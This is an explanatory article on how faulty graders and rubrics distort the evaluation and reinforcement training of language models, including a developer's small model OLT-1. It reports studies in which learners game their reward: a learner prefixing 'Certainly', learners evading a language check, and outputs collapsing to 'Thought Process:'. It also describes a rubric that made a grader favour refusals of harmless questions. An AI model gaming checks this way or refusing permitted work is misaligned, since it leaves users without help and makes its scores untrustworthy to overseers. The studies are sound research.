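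Such errors can survive careful checking by people. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model gets credit for a problem if its code passes automatic tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a new audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem.

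They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so solutions that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
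- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

A test that requires a function name the task never mentions can reject a correct answer because of its form, as Qwen does when it objects to incomplete phrasing. A test that checks for features the task never describes is like an AI grader that adds its own requirements to a criterion.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed. But the 82 faulty problems are already 16% of the 500. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only slightly above the 80.9% that the best models had reached. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled the software's release notes, which described the detail that the tests required. A model that has seen the answer can therefore pass a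 faulty test that rejects other correct solutions.

OLT-1's developer also replaced his AI grader with a fixed program. Josh T reports that it ran 180 tests in 0.79 seconds, whereas 200 rounds with Gemma had taken 20 minutes. One of its rules required the answer to "does ice float?" to contain "float" and "water", so "it floats. less dense." would fail because it doesn't mention water.

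## How should "I don't know" and half-right answers be scored?

A wrong answer should score lower than "I don't know", and "I don't know" should earn full credit only on questions the developer knows the learner hasn't covered. Without both rules, the scoring rewards either guessing or saying "I don't know" too often. A half-right answer should earn credit for the part that is right, because a score that accepts only complete answers can hide much of a learner's progress. Developers also need to check that their grader doesn't mark replies down just for sounding unsure.

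### When does a guess pay?

Many tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a chance c of being right earns c points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever c is above zero.

Abstention becomes worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs something. If it costs L points, the average score for answering is

c − (1 − c)L

This is above zero only if c is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). If we call this break-even confidence t, then L = t ÷ (1 − t). A developer who wants the learner to answer only when its confidence is above t can give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t ÷ (1 − t) for an error. The average score for answering then simplifies to (c − t) ÷ (1 − t).

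With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A learner that is 60% sure scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so it should abstain. It should also abstain on a scale without negative numbers, which gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. On that scale, it scores 0.6 on average by answering and 0.75 by abstaining.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering at 30% confidence | At 60% | At 90% |
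|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | 0.00 |

The right threshold depends on the learner's stage and on the harm a wrong answer could do. A beginner with a 30% chance of being right scores best by not answering under any threshold above 0.3, so a developer who wants it to attempt new material should keep the penalty for wrong answers small.

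### Do existing tests reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing factual errors. They argue that this helps explain why language models still produce confident falsehoods after training meant to reduce them. Developers favour models and methods that score well, and a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know".

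They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question, as some human exams do. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, the figure that the team used later.)

The team's follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two models on 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with one point deducted per error, it would score about −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5 mini about −5. When instructed never to abstain, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5 mini's lower accuracy had come from declining questions, not from having less knowledge.

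The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, so its score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. The experiment supports the argument about which methods developers adopt, but it doesn't test whether training under a different scoring rule would produce a model with fewer false answers.

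### Does stating the rule change what models do?

The four leading models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule required abstention to rise.

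A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is estimating how likely it is to be right. One of the models declined to answer 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, although it got 32% of those 483 right when told always to answer. Training helped only in part. After Moon trained this model to follow two thresholds, it answered 17% of questions at 0.3, a threshold not used in training, but 31% at the stricter 0.5. A request to keep replies short made it answer almost every question, even at 0.75.

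The study is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers only short factual questions. Still, if models of this size don't adjust to a stated penalty, OLT-1 is unlikely to with its 1.7 million parameters. For such a learner, the scoring rule matters because the scores are used in training and the developer draws conclusions from them.

### What the two OLT-1 rubrics rewarded

On the scale without negative numbers, guessing scores better than abstaining when the guess's chance of passing is higher than the average credit for an abstention. If awkward replies count as passes, Qwen passed 9% of the 216 abstentions in the developer's audit, so a guess with more than a 9% chance of passing was a better choice than "I don't know".

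The revised rubric has the opposite fault. Josh T made every on-topic "I don't know" count as good, which raises the threshold to 1, so even a learner that was certain of its answer would score no higher by giving it. If the grader applied the rule as written, a learner that knew nothing could reply "I don't know" to every question and get 100% for understanding and 100% good verdicts.

The re-test gives no sign that OLT-1 benefited much from this loophole, since Qwen graded only 12% of its replies as good. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model on the score. Moon cites a 2026 study by Che and colleagues in which models given the option to abstain during reinforcement learning could end up always abstaining.

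### How to close the loophole

The fix is to credit "I don't know" only on questions outside the learner's scope, and to include enough questions inside it. Without in-scope questions, a learner can score perfectly by always abstaining. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stress test of 100 questions for which the right response was always to abstain, so a program that printed "ABSTAIN" every time would get full marks. The paper also reports a separate 50-question evaluation that included answerable questions. In that evaluation, the instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini decline 10% of the questions they could have answered.

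To see how many in-scope questions are enough, suppose a learner answers 60% of them correctly and declines 80% of out-of-scope questions. For simplicity, every other reply earns 0.

| 100 test questions | This learner's score | Score for always saying "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 inside scope, 20 outside | 64 | 20 |
| 50 inside, 50 outside | 70 | 50 |
| 20 inside, 80 outside | 76 | 80 |

In the last test, the silent learner scores higher. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this, because the other learner's rates stay at 60% and 80% whatever the mix of questions, and the silent learner's stay at 0% and 100%. A developer who needs a single number can average the two rates, which gives 70% for the other learner and 50% for the silent one. A learner that never abstains can't get above 50% either, if every answer it gives outside its scope is wrong.

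Questions inside the scope still need a penalty for wrong answers. Otherwise a wrong guess and "I don't know" both score 0, and guessing again raises the learner's average score.

This rule is easier to apply to a staged learner than to a large model, because the staged learner's developer has a record of what he taught. A program could check each question against OLT-1's 311 concepts and label it for the grader. However, the model may not have mastered every concept on the list, and a question that joins two familiar concepts may require a comparison it never learned. For questions meant to be out of scope, topics that appear nowhere in the training material are safer.

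### Do AI graders mark down uncertainty?

A good scoring rule can still fail if the grader penalizes cautious wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five graders on answers that people had marked right or wrong. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the facts, and gave each grader a reference answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were correct and 156 were wrong.

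| Grader | Correct answers accepted, plain → unsure | Wrong answers accepted, plain → unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 53.2% → 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 32.1% → 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 14.7% → 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 8.3% → 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 17.9% → 11.4% |

Every grader except GPT-4 Turbo passed fewer answers, both right and wrong, when the wording sounded unsure. By the equation for the measured pass rate, a learner that is right 60% of the time would score 78% with Llama 3 8B if it sounded neutral and 34% if it sounded unsure. Human judges showed almost no such effect, agreeing with the correct labels 87.3% of the time for plain answers and 87.0% for unsure ones, although this comparison used only 100 answers of each kind.

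The paper concludes that larger graders are more robust, but GPT-4o lost 19 points while Llama 3 70B lost 3. The drop also depended on the answers being graded, as GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points on a second set written by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Confident phrases such as "very confidently" also lowered some scores, but by much less.

Choosing between two replies can be riskier than grading one. Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's answers over those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers, it chose them only 22.8% of the time. Training a learner on pairs of replies ranked this way could therefore teach it to sound certain. Changing the grader's instructions reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

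All five graders are now old. This bias alone can't explain why Qwen marked most of OLT-1's "I don't know" replies bad, because those replies contained no answer, whereas the five graders' unsure replies did.

More recent graders can recognise an abstention when they have a separate label for it. Moon used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to label replies as correct, wrong or not attempted. On 240 randomly chosen replies, its labels matched carefully checked ones 97.1% of the time. The model didn't have to decide how many points an abstention was worth. A developer can do the same by having the grader choose the label and a program assign the points.

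Searching for set phrases is a poor substitute for the grader's label. In Moon's main test, 12.7% of replies were abstentions declared in the first sentence, and another 7.7% were abstentions with no declaration there. A program that looked for a declaration in the first sentence would have missed more than a third of the abstentions.

### Three ways to score a half-right answer

OLT-1's reply about ice and metal answered one of the question's two parts. It scores 0 under all-or-nothing scoring and 0.5 under per-part scoring. Ordered categories put it between a full answer and a wrong one, for example as "awkward", but the developer still has to decide how many points "awkward" gets.

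If a learner gets each part of a two-part question right with probability a, and the parts are independent, it gets both right with probability a². At 50% per part, it passes only 25% of these questions under all-or-nothing scoring. If "awkward" counts as a full pass, the pass rate is the probability of getting at least one part right, which is 1 − (1 − a)².

| Chance of getting each part right | All-or-nothing score | Per-part score | Score if "awkward" counts as a pass |
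|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All-or-nothing scoring hides early progress. Suppose a learner improves from getting 10% of parts right to 20%. On 100 two-part questions, its complete answers rise from about 1 to about 4, which chance could easily produce. Its correct parts rise from about 20 to about 40 out of 200, which chance is much less likely to produce. Counting "awkward" as a pass hides late progress, because improving from 80% to 100% per part adds only 4 points to the score. OLT-1's understanding score has this weakness under the revised rubric. Giving "awkward" half credit makes the average equal to the per-part score if the grader uses "awkward" only for answers that are exactly half right.

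The parts of a real question are rarely independent. A learner that understands density can probably answer both the part about ice and the part about metal, and one that doesn't will probably miss both. If a learner gets each part right 50% of the time, it could get both right anywhere from 0 to 50% of the time, depending on how the successes overlap. A developer can measure the overlap only by recording a verdict for each part of each answer.

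All-or-nothing scoring gives less credit for lucky guesses. On questions with two yes-or-no parts, a learner that guesses gets about 50% of the parts right but only about 25% of the whole questions. All-or-nothing scoring also suits tasks where half an answer is useless, such as writing a computer program that has to run. For a learner at an early stage, per-part scores are more informative, and the share of fully correct answers can separately measure whether it can combine what it knows.

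### Can the scoring rule create a sudden jump?

The same arithmetic is behind a dispute about large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that seemed absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right. If accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of perfect answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a sudden jump at the end.

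According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, other researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit and reported smooth, predictable progress instead of sudden jumps. The survey disputes that the jumps disappeared. It also questions the test those researchers used to look for jumps across a wider set of tasks. Under that test, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would not have counted as a jump.

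Other evidence suggests that scoring explains some jumps but not all. The 2022 paper had already used partial-credit measures on three tasks, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice tests. Performance improved only after a model's general prediction error fell below a certain level, even when performance was measured by the probability the model assigned to the correct choice, which can rise gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores but still reports abrupt changes in small models.

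So partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth curve, and a flat score under all-or-nothing grading doesn't prove that a learner is improving undetected. OLT-1's flat overnight score could have hidden gains on single parts of questions, or the model could have stopped improving. Regrading saved replies from the first and last batches part by part would help show which happened, provided the questions in both batches were about equally hard.

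## What does a faulty score do to the model trained on it?

A wrong verdict can affect the learner in three ways. The teacher may replace a sound answer with another one for the learner to copy. Training may make sound replies rarer because they earned no reward. The developer may also keep or discard a new version of the learner because of a misleading score. Training can still work with a surprising amount of random error, but false passes that the learner can learn to trigger are much more damaging. False fails generally do less harm, unless the grader keeps failing a habit that the developer wants the learner to have.

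### Corrections that replace sound answers

OLT-1 trained on Qwen's rewrites of the replies Qwen had graded awkward or bad. When Qwen graded "it floats. less dense." as awkward, OLT-1 presumably received a full sentence to imitate, although its answer was already right. This does little harm if the new sentence is also correct.

The "I don't know" replies matter more. Qwen graded 97% of the 216 in the audit below "good", so it presumably rewrote about 210 of them. If a rewritten reply answers the question, the learner practises making claims about things it never learned. Josh T doesn't publish the corrections, so we can't tell how many of them answer the question.

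Bad corrections may also have reached later tests. Josh T added 100 tests per training cycle, with expected keywords taken from stored replies. If those replies include Qwen's corrections, any mistakes in the corrections become part of the answer key.

### Rubric edits that pass validation

A rubric can introduce errors like these even after a developer has checked it. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (also at ICLR 2026 as *When Rubrics Backfire*), Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied graders that choose the better of two replies. Developers usually validate such a grader by comparing its choices with people's on a benchmark, then use it on other material. The researchers looked for rubrics that would pass this check but fail on a second collection of replies, the target set.

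The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, repeatedly rewrite the rubric in response to examples presented as the grader's mistakes. The benchmark examples were real mistakes, but the target-set examples were pairs the grader had judged correctly, which the researchers labelled as mistakes without telling DeepSeek-V3. The researchers kept only rubrics that did at least as well as the original on a held-out part of the benchmark, and from these chose the one with the lowest accuracy on the target set.

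The table shows the accuracy of the grader, Qwen3-14B, in percent. Guessing would score 50%. The "tuned" column gives results for a rubric that the researchers optimised only for the benchmark.

| Benchmark and target pair | Benchmark, original → misleading | Target, original | Target, tuned | Target, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Real) | 72.8 → 73.2 | 61.9 | 60.4 | 52.4 |
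| Helpfulness (Ultra-Creative) | 72.8 → 72.1 | 59.1 | 58.2 | 54.5 |
| Harmlessness (SafeRLHF-RMB) | 68.6 → 70.6 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 54.7 |
| Harmlessness (Anthropic-SafeRLHF) | 67.4 → 69.1 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 62.7 |

In the worst case, target accuracy fell by 27.9 points while benchmark accuracy rose by 2. The edits changed how much each criterion counted. One harmlessness rubric treated not engaging as the safest choice, so the grader preferred refusals even when the question was harmless. A benchmark's overall accuracy will not reveal such a shift if the shift affects few of its pairs.

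Reading the rubrics would not have helped much, since human judges and two language models tended to prefer the misleading versions in blind comparisons. Checking against a second benchmark did not reduce the 27.9-point loss, and a majority vote of three graders recovered at most 3.7 points on any target set.

The 27.9-point loss came from a deliberate search that used examples from the target set. Tuning on the benchmark alone is closer to what an honest developer does, and it changed target accuracy by −4.7 to +2.4 points. A developer is therefore unlikely to lose 28 points by accident, but could lose about 5 without noticing.

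The bias carried over into training. The researchers used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on the grader's choices, once with the original rubric and once with the misleading one. Under a separate judge, the model trained with the misleading rubric won 40.2% and 41.7% of comparisons on two target sets. It won 43.1% and 33.7% on the benchmark's own questions, even though the grader's benchmark accuracy had not fallen. Accuracy measures only how often the grader is wrong, and a model can still learn a bad habit if the wrong choices all favour the same kind of reply.

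### Rewards that make sound replies rarer

Many reinforcement learning programs sample several replies to one question and compare their rewards. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of this kind, each reply's influence on training is

(reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely. Suppose a learner gives eight replies to a question outside its knowledge. Seven say "I don't know" and fail, while one guesses and passes. The average reward is 0.125, so the guess gets a value of about +2.6 and each abstention about −0.4. If this keeps happening, the learner will abstain less often.

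A reward can prevent this by giving credit for abstaining when that is appropriate. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for either correctly answering a solvable problem or refusing to answer an unsolvable one. But a refusal counts only if the answer box contains exactly "I don't know", so a reply like OLT-1's "i haven't learned that yet" would earn nothing.

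False fails can also leave the learner with nothing to learn from a question. If all eight replies fail, each reward equals the average and the question has no effect on training. A learner that is right 20% of the time gives eight wrong replies to about 17% of questions. If the grader fails 60% of correct replies and passes no wrong ones, the share of questions with no passes rises to 51%.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 mathematics answers that a fixed checking program had rejected, and found that 38.5% were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such answers confirmed 99.5% of them. Most of the mistaken rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

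Early in training, the program marked every reply wrong for half the questions, while the language models did so for 35%. The researchers then trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck only the rejected answers. This added about 6% to the computation used in training. The table compares the final accuracy, in percent, of learners based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Program alone | Program and TinyV |
|---|---|---|
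| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 |

Nearly all the gain came on HardVerify-Math, which the researchers built from questions whose answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, the average rose by only 0.2 points, although a second learner, already specialised in mathematics, gained 1.6. The false fails seem to have held back learning mainly on the kinds of question where they were common. The researchers also chose training questions known to produce false fails, so the benefit on ordinary questions may be smaller.

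### How much error can training tolerate?

Suppose a correct reply passes with probability s and a wrong one with probability f. A correct reply then earns s − f more reward on average than a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that, if grading errors are random, the learner improves when this difference is positive, learns nothing when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. Even when the learner improves, it does so more slowly than with a perfect grader. The harsh grader from the earlier worked case has s − f = 0.35, so a learner could still improve under it if the grader's errors were random.

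In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning. The results show that tolerance for these errors varies greatly.

| Error in training | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors |
| Rewards reversed on 30% of questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Performance collapsed |
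| Rewards reversed on 10% of individual replies, programming | A loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points |
| A model's own wrong answers used as the answer key, mathematics | A loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 with 100% |

So no single error rate is safe for every learner. The errors in the last row are harder to repair because they follow the model's own mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that five newer training methods did no better than standard GRPO on labels with these errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which AI graders with 81% accuracy or less left a learner worse than when it started, while those with at least 92% improved it.

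False passes harm the trained model more than false fails do, even when s − f is the same. When s − f was 0.3, a programming model scored 14.6 if most grading errors were false passes and 16.0 if most were false fails, compared with 20.8 when there were no grading errors.

#### When errors follow a pattern

The harm from a patterned error depends on how the learner can respond to it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with sums such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756", which a program can always solve correctly. With a perfect grader, their learners improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then deliberately added faults to the grader.

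One faulty grader rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. The learners stopped using that format and reached nearly the same accuracy, but later. Another grader rejected every correct answer in English. One learner switched to Chinese, and the other fooled the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both kept improving. But if a grader fails every reply on a subject, changing how it answers won't help the learner, and it can't learn that subject.

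False passes did more damage. When the grader accepted any reply containing "Certainly", one learner began its replies with that word and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when trained with a perfect grader. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The learner earned the reward by writing code, but nothing ran that code and the learner made up the output, which ruined its arithmetic.

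The grader's initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. A grader that accepted answers close to the right one on either side halted progress. One that accepted close answers on only one side made fewer errors at first, but the learners did worse. Where learning had stalled, using a perfect grader at every tenth step restored most of the progress, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step.

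A learner can't exploit random scoring errors because they change unpredictably from one reply to the next. Errors that follow a pattern do more harm when the learner can easily produce that pattern, and the most harm when producing it interferes with the task.

These experiments also suggest why false fails could be worse for OLT-1 than for the learners that gave up a notation, which lost nothing of value. A learner that adapts to Qwen's verdicts would stop using fragments, which may not matter, but it would also stop admitting ignorance, which is a real loss. Qwen passed so few abstentions on unfamiliar questions that s − f may have been negative there, even if it was positive overall. In that case, Qwen's grading could improve a learner's physics while training it not to say "I don't know".

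That is only a prediction, because Josh T's posts describe training on corrections rather than numerical rewards. The research also covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

Training can offset some grading errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adjusts the training updates for the grader's error rates. It estimates the false-fail rate by sending some rejected answers to a second checker. In a test where false fails depended on format, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the adjustment and 20.4 without it. But the adjustment failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

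### Meeting the rubric without doing the task

A checklist gives a learner other ways to earn reward without doing what the developer wants. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that a weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missing essential one. The earlier medical rubric gives 5 points for the likely cause, 3 for when to see a doctor and 1 for plain language. If its author adds three easy criteria worth 1 point each, a reply that gets only the cause right earns 5 ÷ 12, or 0.42. A reply that gets the cause wrong but meets every other criterion earns 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58, so training will favour it. The rubric's author can prevent this by requiring some criteria to be met together before any of them earns credit.

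The grader can also cause a faulty score by crediting criteria that the reply doesn't meet. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks this by having a stronger grader from another model family score the same replies every 20 training steps. If the learner is exploiting the training grader, the gap between the two scores grows. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with medical rubrics in which, under a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the learner had not met rose from 39% to 65%.

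A strong grader showed no such rise, but judges who compared the replies without a rubric still preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4% of questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of result to the rubric. Its rubrics rewarded completeness more directly than they penalised wordiness, factual drift and irrelevance, so replies could get worse while meeting more criteria. The judges in that paper were AI models too, and might have had their own preferences.

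In extreme cases, the learner stops attempting the task. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI grader that tended to accept phrases that usually open a line of reasoning. Eventually, 94% of the learner's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another AI grader, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty replies.

### Why real progress disappears from the score

A developer deciding whether to keep a new version needs to know how much better it is than the old one. By the earlier equation for the measured pass rate, a change in the true share of correct replies appears in the score as

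measured change = (s − f) × true change

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent form, which holds only if the grader treats both versions alike. The next table shows what happens when a learner improves from 50% to 60% correct.

| | Harsh grader (s = 0.40, f = 0.05) | Good grader (s = 0.95, f = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 22.5% | 50% |
| Score after | 26% | 59% |
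| Measured gain | 3.5 points | 9 points |
| Margin of error, 100 replies per version | ±12 points | ±14 points |
| Replies per version for an 80% chance of detecting the gain | about 2,350 | about 480 |

Batches of 100 rounds are too small to show the gain reliably with either grader, but showing it takes about five times as many replies with the harsh grader as with the good one. A developer who kept whichever version scored higher on 100 replies would choose the worse one about 28% of the time with the harsh grader and 10% with the good one. OLT-1's overnight score stayed flat, and grading this harsh could also have hidden modest progress there.

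Dividing the measured gain by s − f recovers the true gain on average but also increases the uncertainty. With the harsh grader, 3.5 ± 12 points becomes 10 ± 34. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that such corrections become unstable when s − f is small, and the uncertainty grows further when the developer has to estimate s and f from a sample.

The grader's error rates may also differ between the two versions of the learner. If the learner adopts the teacher's phrasing, the share of its correct answers that the grader accepts (s) might rise from 0.40 to 0.60. With 5% of wrong answers also accepted, its score would then rise from 22.5% to 32.5% even if it still got only 50% of answers right. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) estimated error rates separately for two conditions in an interactive test. Using these separate rates shrank the difference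 between the conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with a plausible range from −14.6 to +19.7, so even its direction was uncertain.

### OLT-1's promotion gate

OLT-1's promotion gate had a different weakness, because its tests missed most of the model's concepts. Josh T describes an automated process that runs a set of tests, picks a likely cause of the failures, trains a copy of the affected component and retests it. If the copy scores better without losing too much elsewhere, it replaces the current version, subject to human review. The developer's own set of 79 tests covered only 83 of the model's 311 concepts, so a change could damage the other 228 without lowering the score.

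Josh T reports that during a series of 100-round batches, the gate promoted a change that scored +0.065, presumably a rise of 6.5 percentage points, or about five more tests passed. In the teacher's grading of the next batch, classification fell from 67% to 0% and quantity from 25% to 0%.

The developer traced the losses to a fault in the review material, the old examples mixed into new training so that the model doesn't forget them. The program identified each example's concepts by searching the reply for their names, so it dropped 36 concepts whose names never appear in their replies. One was "type_of", which a reply such as "a dog is an animal" expresses without using the words. The model therefore trained without reminders of these concepts, and the gate's tests did not reveal the damage.

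The evidence for the collapse is weaker than the evidence for the coverage gap, which can be counted directly. Each category had only about six or seven replies per batch, and the same unreliable grader judged them. After he repaired the review material, classification stayed between 17% and 33%, so the 67% may have been a lucky batch.

He enlarged the set to 407 tests, with at least one for every concept. For most concepts, this would reveal a complete loss, but a single test can't measure how well the model has learned a concept.

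In *Origin Part 3*, however, Josh T describes the gate turning down good changes, rather than accepting a harmful one as in the other account. He claims that it "kept rejecting promotions" because the faulty grader could not detect real improvements. A gate can make both mistakes, but his explanation for the rejections doesn't fit his own description of the gate, which compares test results and doesn't use Qwen's verdicts.

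Qwen's corrections could still have influenced the outcome, because they were used to train candidate versions. If bad corrections made those versions worse, rejecting them was correct. The coverage gap could also have caused wrongful rejections, since an improvement confined to the 228 untested concepts would not have raised the score. But Josh T doesn't identify any rejected version that later proved better, so the harmful promotion is better documented than wrongful rejections are.

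## How can a faulty grader be told from a weak learner?

A developer can tell a faulty grader from a weak learner by changing one thing at a time. They can give the same learner easier questions, apply a second rubric to the same replies, or have the grader score replies whose quality they already know. These checks take little work and usually show whether the grading is at fault. Measuring how good the learner is takes more work, because people have to label a sample of its replies. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work.

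### Read the prompts and verdicts

OLT-1's developer found his grading problem by reading prompts and verdicts, but only after 2,455 rounds. A small team can read them after the first hundred or so rounds.

It helps to sort the replies by type before reading them, such as full sentences, fragments, half-right answers, abstentions and off-topic replies. If one reply in ten is an abstention, a random sample of 50 contains only about five, so reading 20 replies of each type is safer. If the grader wrongly fails 15% of one type, a sample of 20 replies of that type has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong verdict. If it wrongly fails only 5%, the chance drops to 64%.

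The reader needs a list of what the learner has covered and should decide on a verdict before looking at the grader's. The grader's reasons are also useful, as when Qwen's note about "incomplete phrasing" showed that it was marking a correct answer down for its grammar. Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software makes the grader explain every verdict, but they warn that these explanations are rationalisations after the fact and can't replace human review.

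Reading a sample of graded replies can reveal that verdicts are wrong and suggest why. It can't show how many points the learner lost to those errors, because a sample sorted by type doesn't have the same mix of replies as the full run. Unfair verdicts also don't show that the learner is strong, since a weak learner can receive unfair grades too.

### Compare old and new questions under both rubrics

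OLT-1's re-test changed the questions and the rubric together, so nobody can tell which change raised the score. A four-cell comparison separates the two effects. The developer freezes the learner, collects its replies to the old and new questions, and has the same grader score every reply once with each rubric. The definition of a pass has to stay the same.

The table shows three invented results. All of them start at 28% and end at 58%, as OLT-1's scores did.

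| Invented case | Old prompts, old rubric | Old prompts, new rubric | New prompts, old rubric | New prompts, new rubric | Average effect of grading | Average effect of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 34% | 52% | 58% | +6 | +24 |
| B | 28% | 52% | 34% | 58% | +24 | +6 |
| C | 28% | 52% | 46% | 58% | +18 | +12 |

In case A, the old questions were too hard and the rubric mattered little. In case B, most of the rise came from the rubric. Case C is mixed, because the new rubric adds 24 points on the old prompts but only 12 on the new ones. A rule that gives credit for half-right answers could produce this pattern, since it would change fewer scores if few of the new prompts contain two-part questions.

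The effect of grading is easier to measure than the effect of difficulty, because both rubrics score the same replies. Suppose there are 100 replies to each set of prompts. If the new rubric turns 24 fails into passes and changes nothing else, the pass rate rises by 24 points, with a margin of error of about 8. The difference between 28% on the old prompts and 34% on the new ones has a margin of about 13 points, so it could easily be chance. With 400 replies to each set, that margin falls to about 6.

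A grader also changes some verdicts when it grades the same replies twice with the same rubric. Counting those changes gives a baseline, and a rubric's effect means little unless it is larger than that baseline.

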